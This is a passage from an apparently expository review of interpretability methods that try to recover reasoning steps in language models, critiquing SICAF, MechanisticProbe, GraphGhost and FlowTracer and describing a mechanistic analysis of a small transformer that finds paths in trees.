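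Other work applies influence functions to reasoning, but to study the effect of training data. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) computes scores for whole examples, sequences and tokens to find which training data affect performance on mathematics and code. *Step-Resolved Data Attribution for Looped Transformers* comes closer to SICAF's aim. A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same layers several times, and the method splits a training example's influence into one part for each pass. This can show at which passes the example matters, even when positive and negative effects cancel in the total. It does not identify the intermediate result the model computes at each pass.

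### Reading influence token by token

Grosse and colleagues also split influence by layer and by token, but they warn that a token's share is not exactly that token's influence. The share depends on the vector at that position, which contains information from earlier words, and on gradients that flow back from later words. For example, if the model gathered information about a phrase at the next comma, the comma could get a high score even though a word in the phrase mattered more.

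Influence scores are also shifted by one word, because a language model predicts the next token at each position. If the phrase "President George Washington" is influential because the model is learning to predict "George", the highlighted word is "President". If SICAF's scores work in the same way, the score of "gave" in the Christina sentence mostly reflects the prediction of "a". The model predicts "Christina" at the final "to", but the published table for this sentence stops at "gave".

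As an alternative, Grosse and colleagues consider how the best parameters would change if one erased a single token. To erase a token the model has to predict, they remove its term from the loss. For a token the model reads, they found no satisfying definition of erasure and settled for replacing its vector with zeros. This method comes closer to measuring what a particular word contributes, but it still concerns training.

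### The scores for the Christina sentence

The appendix of the SICAF paper lists scores for three sentences at all 12 layers. The table below shows some of the scores for the Christina sentence, using the EAP circuit. Layer 6 represents the middle layers because it is the most favourable to the claim about "gave", as the only layer from 3 to 8 where "gave" scores highest.

| Token | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
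|---|---|---|---|
| Christina | 1.834 | 0.160 | 0.431 |
| Amy (first mention) | 0.906 | 0.163 | 0.438 |
| went | 0.562 | 0.183 | 0.501 |
| the | 0.518 | 0.161 | 0.472 |
| restaurant | 0.797 | 0.172 | 0.486 |
| Amy (second mention) | 0.906 | 0.163 | 0.438 |
| gave | 0.553 | 0.185 | 0.499 |

The claim about the early layers has some support. "Christina" and "Amy" have the two highest scores at layer 0 with all three circuit-finding methods. But in a sentence about Danielle and Andrew that ends "Andrew gave a computer to", "Andrew" scores lower than "of" and "at" at layer 0. A high score for a name would also be weak evidence that the model has identified it as a candidate answer, since an unusual or unpredictable word could score high for other reasons.

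For the middle layers, "went" is a natural comparison with "gave" because it is also a verb but does not indicate who receives the ring. Their EAP scores differ by at most 0.014 at every layer. In a third sentence, which ends "Jose decided to give it to", "decided" scores higher than "give" at every layer with all three methods. These scores therefore do not single out the act of giving.

In the final layers, every score rises, including those of "gave" and "Amy". Between layers 10 and 11, "Amy" gains 0.186 and "the" gains 0.232. At layer 11, "Christina" and "Amy" have the two lowest scores in the sentence, and "went" scores slightly higher than "gave". The correct answer has the lowest EAP score at layer 11 in all three sentences. The last layers may still use the names, because self-influence does not measure use. But since "the" rises by more than "Amy", the rise of "Amy" is not evidence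 that the model is now working out the recipient.

### Two mentions, one score

All three methods give the two mentions of "Amy" identical scores at all 12 layers. Yet the task depends on telling them apart, because the second mention makes "Amy" the wrong answer. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, duplicate-token and induction heads act at the second mention and play no comparable role at the first.

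Scores computed separately for each occurrence of a word should differ, because GPT-2 adds a different position vector to each token before the first layer, and attention then brings in different earlier words. A name should also be easier for the model to predict once it has appeared. The identical numbers suggest that the team either scored each distinct word once and copied the score to every occurrence, or combined the occurrences into one score. The team does not describe either step, so this is an inference from the tables.

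The other sentences fit this explanation. "Andrew" has the same scores both times it appears, apart from two apparent misprints. The two uses of "to" in "decided to give it to" also have the same scores, although the model has to predict a verb after the first and a name after the second. Words also keep nearly the same rank from one sentence to another. Seven tokens occur in both the Christina and the Danielle sentences, and at layer 11 of the EAP circuits they rank in the same order, except that "to" and "Then" swap places. The "to" in the Christina table comes from "went to the restaurant", while the "to" in the Danielle sentence is where the model chooses the answer.

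The scores depend partly on the sentence, since "the" scores 0.472 at layer 11 in one sentence and 0.451 in the other. But if each word has only one score per sentence, the method cannot represent a step such as "this name occurred before", even if the model performs it.

### The peak moves with the method

The Danielle sentence also shows how much the pattern across layers depends on the circuit-finding method. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the sentence's tokens, leaving out one value of 1456 that is almost certainly a misprint for 1.456.

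| Layer | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.052–0.064 | 2.380–2.860 |
| 3 | 0.092–0.113 | 0.125–0.151 |
| 4 | 1.424–1.714 | 0.123–0.152 |
| 5 | 0.116–0.143 | 0.116–0.143 |
| 11 | 0.412–0.493 | 0.412–0.493 |

Every token, including the comma and the full stop, peaks at layer 4 with EAP and at layer 2 with EAP-IG. Changing the attribution method cannot move a stage of the model's reasoning by two layers. In the Christina sentence, neither layer has a peak of this kind.

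Switching from EAP to EAP-IG multiplies every token's score at layer 2 by about 45 and divides every score at layer 4 by 11 or 12. These nearly uniform changes within each layer suggest a cause that affects whole layers, since a step that involved the names or the verb should affect some tokens more than others. The two circuits may contain different components in those layers, which would change the set of parameters in the calculation. Scaling is another possible cause, because the printed algorithm rescales the Hessian separately for each layer but omits the multiplication by c that should follow, although the main text includes it.

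One token, "Danielle", seems to change rank between the methods. At layer 0, it has the lowest score in the sentence with EAP, 0.163, and the highest with EAP-IG, 1.090. If both scores are correct, only EAP-IG gives evidence that the model starts by identifying this name. But 0.163 may be a misprint for 1.63, which would be the highest score and match the pattern for the first name in the other two sentences. The score at layer 1, 0.047, would also fit its neighbours if it were 0.47.

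Zhang and colleagues interpret differences between the methods as differences in reasoning. They associate EAP with a focus on the final layers and faster decisions, and the other two methods with a more gradual build-up of information. But all three methods give identical scores at layers 10 and 11 for the Christina sentence. Even where the scores differ, the model does the same computation at the same speed, whichever method the investigator uses to select a circuit.

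### Missing controls and useful results

SICAF does not intervene on any step of the tree. Edge attribution patching estimates how single connections affect the output, and the faithfulness scores measure each circuit as a whole. Neither shows whether a middle layer represents Amy as the giver, or whether later layers use that information to find the recipient.

The paper also reports no baseline for the token scores, such as a scrambled sentence, a network with random parameters or a random circuit of the same size. The dataset already contains altered sentences that could serve as baselines. In the original sentence, Laura gives the snack to Amy. One altered version makes Nicholas the giver, so "Amy" and "Laura" become about equally likely answers. Another makes Amy the giver, so the answer changes to "Laura". If the self-influence scores kept the same pattern in all three versions, they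 could not reflect how the model chooses between the names.

A different verb would be informative too. Another sentence in the dataset ends "afterwards Vanessa said to". Nobody gives anything in that sentence, but the answer is still the name that occurs only once. The verb may help the model predict that a person's name comes next, but it does not determine which name.

The circuit-finding results are more useful. They support the earlier finding that averaging gradients improves on plain EAP, and the small EAP-IG-KL circuit agrees well with the heads that path patching identified. Zhang and colleagues, in *EAP-GP* (2025), later developed this part of the work by following a different path between the two inputs to avoid regions where gradients are nearly flat. They tested their method on six datasets and three sizes of GPT-2, and compared its circuits with hand-annotated ones. Restricting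 influence calculations to a circuit is also a reasonable way to reduce the computation they require.

In their discussion of SICAF's limitations, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one task and mainly one model, and that the method may require too much computation for larger models. They do not discuss whether self-influence is the right quantity for inferring a reasoning tree, which testing more tasks and models would not settle.

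### An experiment that would test the tree

The inner node of the proposed tree is "Amy is the giver". In the Christina sentence the giver is also the repeated name, so a model could choose correctly by tracking either. Two new sentences would separate them:

- Then, Christina and Amy went to the restaurant. Amy, sitting beside Christina, gave a ring to
- Then, Christina and Amy went to the restaurant. Christina, sitting beside Amy, gave a ring to

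Both names occur twice in each sentence, so counting mentions does not help. Avoiding the most recent name gives the wrong answer. A model that identifies the giver should predict "Christina" in the first sentence and "Amy" in the second.

The first step would be to check whether both the original and the fine-tuned GPT-2 small can do this for several hundred such pairs, with the names in both orders. They may fail, because in Wang and colleagues' tests, a second mention of the correct name made errors far more common, although the giver had not changed. If the model fails on the new pairs, it probably does not use the proposed tree for the ordinary sentences either.

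If it succeeds, researchers could next look for the inner node by swapping vectors. They would run both sentences, copy the vector at "gave" from the second run into the first, and let the later layers recompute. If the middle layers store the giver there, the answer should change from "Christina" to "Amy". The model might store this information elsewhere, so they should repeat the swap at every position and layer. A swap at the final "to" in the last layers would prove little, because the vector there may already contain the answer.

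A successful swap at "gave" would not show whether the vector represents the giver or the recipient, but a second continuation could. Suppose both sentences continue after "gave" with "a ring as a present. The present was from". The correct answer is now the giver, who is "Amy" in the first sentence. Later words cannot affect the vector at "gave", so it is the same as before. If it represents the giver, the swap should change this answer from "Amy" to "Christina" and the answer to the original question from "Christina" to "Amy". If it represents the recipient, there is no reason to expect both changes. As a control, swapping in a vector from a sentence that differs only in using "handed" instead of "gave" should leave both answers unchanged.

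To find the connections that carry this information, researchers would need a circuit that distinguishes positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that edge attribution patching usually adds up a connection's scores across positions. A score of 100 at one position and −100 at another cancel, so the most important connection can look irrelevant. On the name task in GPT-2 small, allowing such cancellation changed 17 per cent of the connections ranked in the top 1 per cent, compared with 4 per cent when they used different samples of the data. Their version scores each position separately, so it can distinguish what a head does at the first "Amy" from what it does at the second.

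The last part of the experiment would test self-influence by computing it separately for each occurrence of a word and checking whether high scores predict where swaps produce the answers that the tree requires. Researchers should compare its accuracy with that of random scores, word frequency and gradient size alone. Even if the model represents the giver, self-influence would help to locate that step only if it did better than these simpler measures.

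## Reasoning trees recovered from attention patterns

Two years before SICAF, Hou and colleagues developed MechanisticProbe, which looks for reasoning trees in attention weights instead of self-influence scores. Unlike SICAF, it checks its results with a comparison to a randomly initialised model and an experiment that removes attention heads. Whether it finds reasoning steps depends partly on what attention weights can show, which researchers were already disputing in 2019.

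### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights do not explain a model's predictions. They studied text classifiers built from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text word by word, with an attention layer that sets how much each word's vector counts. The weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words, while those two measures agreed well with each other. On many datasets, Jain and Wallace also easily found very different weights that left a prediction almost unchanged.

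Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, were convinced by the correlations but not by the search for other attention weights. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for each text separately, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Even if other weights give the same result, the model's own weights may still have contributed to it. Some of the tasks also did not need attention. On one set of news articles, the classifier's F1 (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) was 0.964 with learned attention weights and 0.960 with equal weights for all words.

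To test whether trained attention weights contain any information about which words matter, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. When this network predicted diabetes from hospital discharge notes, its F1 was 0.753 with the LSTM's weights and 0.404 with equal weights. They also trained a second complete model to make predictions similar to the LSTM's but with different attention. With that model's weights, the simpler network's F1 was 0.503. But on a similar task about anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the originals.

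Attention can indicate which words matter, at least on some tasks. Raw weights are a rough guide, because a large weight on a very small vector moves little information. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a later correction that accounts for vector size. A reasoning tree must also show the order in which the model combines the words and what it computes along the way.

### How MechanisticProbe works

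Hou and colleagues gave models sets of statements and questions whose correct reasoning trees they already knew. In their simplest task, the statements are 16 numbers and the answer is the k-th smallest. The k smallest numbers are the leaves and the answer is the root. For example, in the shorter list 12, 5, 40, 9, 31 with k = 3, the leaves are 5, 9 and 12, and the root is 12. They fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 for each k from 1 to 8.

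For a list of 16 tokens, GPT-2's attention matrices have 36,864 entries, far too many for a simple probe. MechanisticProbe reduces them and predicts the tree as follows:

1. Keep only the attention from the last token, where the model predicts the answer.
2. Average over the heads in each layer, which leaves 12 values for each number in the list.
3. Use these values to predict which statements are useful, by copying the labels of the most similar known examples (a nearest-neighbour classifier).
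4. Take the statements that really are useful and predict each one's height in the tree in the same way.

The team also tested LLaMA-7B, a larger language model, on problems in ordinary English. Each statement in these problems has many tokens, so they averaged the attention over each statement and took the highest value among the question's tokens. They also left out layers whose attention the model did not need.

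A common alternative is to multiply attention weights through the layers to trace longer routes. Hou and colleagues prove that this fails in deep models of this kind. If every token gives the first token at least a share ε of its attention in each layer, then after L layers the first token's share of the multiplied attention is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ. With ε = 0.1 and 32 layers, that minimum is about 97 per cent, whatever the text.

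The probe's score compares its F1, averaged over the classes, with the F1 it gets from a randomly initialised model:

score = (F1 − F1 random) / (1 − F1 random)

A score of 0 means that the trained model's attention predicts no better than random attention, and 1 means perfect prediction. For example, when few-shot LLaMA (with four solved examples in its prompt) had to choose among 24 statements, the F1 for finding the useful ones was 53.25 per cent, against 48.40 per cent for the random model. The score is (53.25 − 48.40) / (100 − 48.40), or about 0.094.

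### Scores for GPT-2 and LLaMA

The table gives accuracy in per cent and scores out of 100. The task in ProofWriter is to decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules, and ARC consists of school science questions.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Finding useful statements | Finding their height |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2nd smallest, before fine-tuning | 0 | 5.9 | 20.7 |
| GPT-2, 2nd smallest, fine-tuned | 99.4 | 93.7 | 98.1 |
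| GPT-2, 8th smallest, before fine-tuning | 0 | 22.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2, 8th smallest, fine-tuned | 91.3 | 78.7 | 93.9 |
| LLaMA few-shot, ProofWriter, 4 statements | 95.1 | 44.8 | 93.3 |
| LLaMA few-shot, ProofWriter, 24 statements | 86.1 | 9.4 | 80.3 |
| LLaMA fine-tuned, ProofWriter, 24 statements | 100 | 17.3 | 94.4 |
| LLaMA few-shot, ARC, one step | 56.3 | 97.5 | 61.7 |

Hou and colleagues then gave the probe the attention from the first layer only, the first two, and so on. In fine-tuned GPT-2, the score for useful numbers rose within the first few layers, while the height score became high only at layer 10. In LLaMA, the score for useful statements levelled off at layer 2, and the height score levelled off in the middle layers. Hou and colleagues conclude that the models first select the relevant statements and then work through the tree.

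The GPT-2 results are strong evidence that fine-tuning changed attention in a way that reflects the sizes of the numbers. Part of this pattern was there before fine-tuning, since for k from 4 to 8 the original GPT-2 scored between 20 and 26 on finding useful numbers, although it never gave the right answer.

### A tree supplied in advance

The probe learns to place statements in a tree whose shape the researchers chose, so a high score does not show that this tree fits better than another. For example, a program could find the third smallest number by collecting the three smallest and taking the largest of them, by removing the smallest number twice and taking the smallest of the rest, or by counting for each number how many others are smaller. All three methods depend on size and give the same answer.

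The supplied tree also leaves out numbers that the answer depends on. In the list 12, 5, 40, 9, 31, 40 and 31 are not leaves, but changing 40 to 1 changes the answer from 12 to 9. A model has to check every number to find the smallest ones.

The late rise in the height score also has a simple explanation. The answer is one of the numbers in the prompt, and the model probably copies it to the output in the final layers. The last token would attend to that number in those layers however the model found it.

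The ProofWriter trees have at most one step because longer problems can be solved in more than one order. In one example, Erin is cold, cold people are rough, and rough people are white. A model could conclude that Erin is rough and then that Erin is white, or first combine the two rules into "cold people are white". Without such problems, the ProofWriter results provide little evidence about multi-step reasoning. ARC includes some two-step problems, on which the height score was 53.4. Researchers have since worked out how a small transformer finds much longer paths through trees, which is a better setting for studying the order of reasoning steps.

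The height score may reflect grammar even in a one-step problem. If the puzzle contains only "Erin is cold" and "If someone is cold then they are rough", the fact is at the bottom and the rule is above it, so a probe could get both heights right by telling facts from rules. When the prompt contained only two statements, even the randomly initialised LLaMA gave a perfect F1 for height, so some surface cue such as order or length must have been enough. (The normalised score is then 0/0, although the paper lists it as 100.) With more statements, the random model's F1 fell to around 50 per cent, but a random model is a poor control for grammar because it has learned none. A better control would run the height classifier on the useless statements. If it also put useless facts at the bottom and useless rules above them, it would be detecting sentence type.

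The method also cannot represent an unstated intermediate result as a node, because its nodes are pieces of the prompt, which are what the last token can attend to. "Erin is rough" is not in the prompt, and neither is "Texas" in the question about Dallas, so neither can be a node. The method misses steps at other token positions too. In the name circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2, the heads that detect the repetition act at the second "Laura", so a probe that uses only the last token's attention would miss them.

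### Right answers without a visible tree

With 24 statements, few-shot LLaMA answered 86 per cent of the ProofWriter questions correctly, but the probe could barely tell which statements were useful. Its average F1 was 53 per cent. If two of the 24 statements are useful, a classifier that labels every statement useless gets about 48 per cent, because it does very well on the useless statements and scores zero on the useful ones. After fine-tuning, LLaMA answered every question correctly, but the score rose only to 17.3.

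This result does not show that LLaMA does not use the premises, since the model must get the necessary information from somewhere. A few heads may select the premises, which averaging over all heads would hide, or the information may arrive through other positions. But the probe does not recover the tree in these cases. The height score of 80.3 does not show otherwise, because the researchers specify which statements are useful before the probe predicts their heights. On ARC, by contrast, the probe finds the useful statements almost perfectly, but LLaMA gets only 56 per cent of the answers right.

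Hou and colleagues also report that tree scores predict accuracy. They drew 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 ProofWriter problems and computed few-shot LLaMA's accuracy and scores on each. Accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the height score, but only 0.27 with the score for useful statements. Differences in problem difficulty could produce these correlations. As the number of statements grows from 4 to 24, accuracy falls from 95 to 86 per cent and the height score from 93 to 80. Samples with more short problems would tend to have both higher accuracy and higher scores, even if the attention pattern contributed nothing to the answers. Computing the correlation separately for each number of statements would remove this effect.

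### Removing the heads that attend by size

Hou and colleagues recognised that a model could encode a tree without using it, so they removed attention heads from GPT-2. They first measured whether each head focuses on numbers of a particular size or on particular positions in the list. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the 10 per cent of heads most selective for size, but changed little when they removed the 40 per cent most selective for position. For k = 1, the model still did well with 90 per cent of heads removed in order of their selectivity for position.

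This shows that GPT-2 uses heads that respond to size. Because the same heads affect the probe's score, the team also concludes that the model reasons by following the tree. But every way of finding the k-th smallest number needs information about size. A model that counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, or that repeatedly strikes out the smallest, would also fail without these heads.

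Swapping vectors would test the order of the steps more directly. In a list whose smallest numbers are 3, 8 and 11, the second smallest is 8. Replacing 3 with 50 makes 11 the second smallest. Researchers could run the model on both lists, then copy the last token's vector from the altered run into the original run at one of the lower layers. If the lower layers pass on which numbers are smallest and the upper layers choose among them, the answer should change to 11, although 3 is still in the original list. If the upper layers rank the numbers again themselves, the answer should stay at 8. An answer of 11 would show that the ranking was complete by that layer, but not whether the copied vector held the two smallest numbers or already held the answer.

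### The correct path in wrong answers

If a pattern of credit shows the model following the right steps, it should be weaker when the model gets the answer wrong. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, tested this with integrated gradients instead of attention. They used a diffusion language model with 355 million parameters, which starts with blanks and fills them in over many passes rather than writing from left to right. They fine-tuned it on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about invented categories. A prompt might state that Rex is a jelpus, that every jelpus is a tumpus, and so on, then ask whether Rex is a rompus or a lempus.

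For every word in the facts, the researchers computed how much more it supports one option than the other. They then measured the share of positive credit that fell on the correct chain of facts and subtracted the share expected by chance. The excess was 0.150 for 286 right answers and 0.138 for 69 wrong ones. Randomly chosen facts averaged −0.020, so the correct chain stands out. But a randomly chosen right answer has a larger excess than a randomly chosen wrong one only 52.4 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. With only 69 wrong answers, the study could have missed a small difference.

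Aswal and Hudelot infer that the model finds the right facts and then uses them incorrectly. That is possible, but word overlap could also explain part of the excess, because the last fact in the chain names the correct option. In their data, credit also grew along the chain towards that fact. A fairer baseline would keep the last fact and choose the others at random. Aswal and Hudelot treat their scores as hypotheses to confirm with interventions.

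Attention can be just as uninformative about errors. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that forbid a model from using a particular word. In the cases where the model was most likely to use the word, the forbidden word in the instruction received a 0.011 share of attention when the model used the word and 0.012 when it didn't.

### GraphGhost: from single tokens to whole solutions

When a model writes out its solution, each token can influence later ones. In *GraphGhost*, Dai, Long and colleagues (2025) trace these influences with transcoders, which replace each MLP with a layer of sparse features that are easier to interpret. Starting from the answer, they estimate which earlier tokens and features contributed to it. They repeat this for each contributing token that the model wrote, until they reach the question, and merge the results into one graph. They can then combine graphs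 from many problems to find recurring nodes.

The team tested the graphs by giving models only the tokens that a graph marks as important and checking whether the answer stayed the same. Tokens chosen by GraphGhost preserved more answers than tokens chosen by attention scores, which did about as badly as random choices on mathematics. This is a useful advance in finding relevant text, although the comparison used only the final layer's attention.

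Across models, the most important nodes are mostly spaces, full stops and the word "the", which do not look like reasoning steps. Silencing a space at layer 27 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, changed 97 per cent of its answers. In one problem, silencing "the" at layer 20 made the model switch from English to Chinese partway through the answer. In another, the model wrongly added 8 pairs of scissors to a total of crayons and got 19. Silencing a full stop at layer 25 led it to the correct answer, 17.

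These interventions show that later computation depends on what the model stores at such positions, but not what it stores there. A change of language suggests that at least some of these nodes support writing in general. Confirming a step such as "leave out the scissors" would require a test that changes only that fact. Dai and colleagues warn against treating the graphs as definitive explanations. In a small model that they trained to find paths, the graph suggested that the model merged neighbouring points in its middle layers and then predicted the next one, which differs from how a person would search.

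### FlowTracer: attention as a training signal

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, return to attention weights and use them to decide which parts of a written solution deserve more credit in training. Their method, FlowTracer, treats each token as a node. The weight W(i, k) is how strongly a later token k attends to an earlier token i, averaged over heads and layers. To ignore routes that never reach the answer, they define

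h(i) = Σₖ W(i, k) h(k), with h = 1 at the answer,

and then rescale each connection to W(i, k) h(k) / h(i).

Suppose that tokens A and B each put 0.6 of their attention on a question token, and that the answer token puts 0.5 on A and 0.1 on B. Then h is 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36 for the question token. The connection from the question to A gets 0.30 / 0.36, or 83 per cent, of the flow, and the connection to B gets the other 17 per cent.

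After rescaling, the shares leaving each token add up to one. Dong and colleagues prove this, but it follows from the definition and would also hold for random attention weights. The calculation therefore produces main routes for any attention pattern, so other evidence is needed to show that those routes matter.

Some of the evidence comes from an intervention on 500 school mathematics problems. The researchers cut Qwen3-4B's solutions off at a random point, blocked attention to 20 per cent of the earlier tokens, and let the model finish. The answer changed in 45.9 per cent of cases when they blocked high-flow tokens, 29.5 per cent for random tokens and 14.9 per cent for low-flow tokens. In one solution, the model had calculated that 84 pages of a book remained, but after the researchers blocked the high-flow tokens, it continued as if 120 remained.

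So high-flow tokens carry information that the model needs. Most are punctuation marks, line breaks, operators and repeated variable names, which fits the idea that a position can hold information about many earlier words. Blocking them damages the solution, but there is no prediction of which new answer should result, so the test doesn't show what each token contributes. The model also samples its words at random, so some answers would change without any blocking, and the comparison doesn't account for this.

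Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, and the standard method here, GRPO, gives every token in a solution the same credit. FlowTracer gives 1.5 times as much credit to the 40 per cent of tokens with the highest flow. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B on five mathematics benchmarks, with solutions of up to about 1,000 tokens.

| Tokens that receive extra credit | Accuracy (%) |
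|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.1 |
| Random tokens | 37.2 |
| High-flow content words | 37.6 |
| Tokens with high plain attention | 38.6 |
| High-flow delimiters, such as punctuation | 38.8 |
| All high-flow tokens | 39.4 |

FlowTracer also improved on GRPO with longer solutions, on other tasks and in Llama models, so the benefit does not seem limited to one setting. But plain attention, without tracing routes, gives 1.5 of the 2.3 points gained here. For the larger Qwen3-8B, it gives 1.9 of 4.0 points, so the flow calculation could account for more of the gain.

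Weighting each token by its exact flow lowered accuracy to 28.7 per cent. This is only weak evidence against the idea that flow measures a token's contribution to the reasoning, because tripling the credit of the high-flow tokens also lowered accuracy, to 29.7 per cent. Very uneven weights may simply make training unstable. Dong and colleagues recommend using flow only to rank tokens, and say they do not claim "that attention fully explains LLM reasoning".

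A gain in training shows that extra credit on certain tokens helps the model learn, but not why. Those tokens might hold intermediate results, or stronger updates at punctuation marks might help the model organise its solutions or decide what to write next. Giving the same extra credit to randomly chosen delimiters would show how much of the gain depends on tracing the flow.

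## A small transformer trained to find paths in trees

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a small model to find the one correct path in a tree, then worked out how the model finds it. Hou and colleagues' method could not show the order in which a model works through a tree, but that order is easier to establish in this case.

### The task

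Each problem is a random binary tree with 16 numbered nodes. The prompt lists the 15 edges as pairs of parent and child, then gives a goal, which is always a leaf, and the root. The model has to output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. In one of the team's examples the root is 9, the goal is 11, and the tree has two branches:

- 9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11
- 9 → 7 → 8 → 14 → 4 → 3 → 2

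The first step is the hard one because the model has to choose between 1 and 7 without writing out any intermediate reasoning, and nothing near the root shows which branch leads to 11.

The model has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees. It cannot have memorised these paths, since the team's formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ possible labelled trees.

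### Climbing from the goal

The model starts at the goal and moves up towards the root, which Brinkmann and colleagues call backward chaining. Suppose it has already written the path as far as 15 and needs the next node. Its heads then add the following nodes to the residual stream at the last position:

| Layer | Node added | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | the goal in the prompt |
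| 2 | 10 | the edge 10 → 11 |
| 3 | 12 | the edge 12 → 10 |
| 4 | 6 | the edge 6 → 12 |
| 5 | 0 | the edge 0 → 6 |
| 6 | 15 | the edge 15 → 0 |

The climb has now reached the current node, 15, and the node just below it on the path is 0, so 0 is the next step.

The heads in layers 2 to 6 are "deduction heads". Each one locates the edge whose child is the last node found and copies that edge's parent. This requires both ends of an edge to be stored at one position, so the head in layer 1 also copies every parent to its child's position. After A followed by B has appeared, an induction head, like those in the name circuit, completes a later A with B, whereas a deduction head completes a later B with A.

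Climbing is easier than descending because a node has only one parent but may have two children. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical study of the same kind of task, points out that finding the path from root to goal requires first finding the path from goal to root and then reversing it.

### Paths longer than five edges

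Layer 1 does the preparation, so the model can climb at most five edges in one pass. In the example, the goal is nine edges from the root, and a climb from 11 stops at 15, which doesn't determine whether the next node after the root should be 1 or 7.

The model can find longer paths by climbing from several nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at positions whose own content is no longer useful, such as commas. The team calls these positions register tokens. For example, one comma might hold 6, 0, 15, 13 and another 13, 5, 1, 9. By layer 4 the last position holds 11, 10, 12, 6. The model can then join the first comma's path at 6 and the second's at 13, which shows that 1 leads to the goal.

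Most register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so the model selects their starting nodes without information about the goal. Each position tends to start from a particular node number. Position 36, for instance, usually starts from node 6, unless that node is a leaf or hasn't appeared yet. The nodes are numbered at random, so this preference is unrelated to the shape of the tree, and some of the partial paths will be useless.

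The model also has a fallback heuristic in its last two layers. For every edge except those from the current node to its children, it lowers the child's score and raises the parent's. It also lowers the scores of nodes already on the path. If all these effects had size 1, then at node 9 the leaves 11 and 2 would get −1, the nodes in the middle of each branch would get 0, and nodes 1 and 7 would get +1. So the heuristic favours children of the current node that are not leaves. Nodes 1 and 7 tie here, but the heuristic helps whenever the wrong child is a leaf. This is common on long paths, because few of the tree's 16 nodes remain for side branches.

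### What each experiment rules out

The team hypothesized the algorithm from the attention weights. Each head puts nearly all its weight on one position, so they could see which edge it used and follow the path up the tree from layer to layer. They did this only for prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, though they found signs of similar mechanisms in a preliminary look at other orders.

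Probes addressed the question of what the model stores. The table gives their F1 scores.

| What the probe reads | Position | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends of an edge | child | 0.11 before layer 1 | 1.00 after layer 1 |
| Both ends of an edge | parent | 0.13 before layer 1 | 0.19 after layer 1 |
| The goal | path | 0.03 before layer 1 | 1.00 after layer 1 |
| A partial path | register tokens | – | 0.93 after layer 4 |
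| Children of the current node | path | 0.00 after layer 4 | 0.98 after layer 6 |

The probes score low before layer 1, so they are not simply reading this information from the input vectors. This does not show that the model uses the information.

To test whether the model uses this information, the team applied causal scrubbing, which replaces an internal value with one that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. Under the hypothesis, layer 4 writes only one thing that matters, the node three edges above the goal, so the team took pairs of trees that share this node and copied the head's output from one tree to the other. They did the same for the other layers. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100 per cent of its performance, on a scale where 0 is uniform guessing.

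This is strong evidence against a forward search at the last position. In a forward search, layer 4 would write nodes below the root, and the swap would bring in the wrong ones. An idle head would also pass the test, since replacing its output changes nothing. But information about the edges reaches the last position only through these six heads, so they can't all be idle. A stricter test would swap in a different node. If researchers replaced the 6 from layer 4 with 14, layer 5 should write 8, the parent of 14, instead of 0.

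On longer paths, the hypothesis still fits the first four layers, but scrubbing the last two made the model give wrong answers with high confidence, so those two layers must do something besides climbing the tree. The model kept most of its performance at all path lengths when the team left the contributions from register tokens and child positions in those layers untouched. The missing information is therefore in those contributions, but the experiment doesn't show exactly what it is.

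Finally, the team replaced the vectors at the register tokens after layer 4 with vectors from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little at five, and a significant effect beyond that. So the model uses the partial paths to reach distant goals, and the lack of effect on short paths rules out general damage to the model. The result fits the five-edge limit well. It is weaker evidence about what the vectors contain, because the team measured how far the model's preference for the right node fell and did not predict which new answer the inserted paths would produce.

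### Right nodes, wrong order

The model works up from the goal, finding 10 before 12 and 12 before 6. Someone who saw only the output 1, 5, 13, 15 and so on would probably draw a tree in which the model starts at 9 and works down. All the nodes in that drawing would be correct, and the model does represent many of them, but the arrows would point the wrong way. The drawing would also show each node only once, although the model starts a new climb from the goal at every step of the output, and it would leave out the partial paths that lead nowhere.

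Layer-by-layer token scores could easily miss this structure because some of the most important intermediate results are stored at commas, and a high score for a comma does not show that it holds 13, 5, 1, 9. MechanisticProbe could detect the climb at the last token but not the climbs at the commas.

### Other models, other algorithms

Later studies found that transformers solve similar problems in several ways. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model on graphs in which a node can have several parents. Unlike most language models, theirs let every position attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. For each node, the model stores a set of nodes connected to it, and each layer merges overlapping sets. The distance these sets cover can therefore double with every layer, while a deduction head adds one edge. The team's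 method found this pattern for almost all test problems in the trained models, but not in an untrained one. The method discards attention that fits neither merging nor copying from relevant nodes, so the models may also use other mechanisms.

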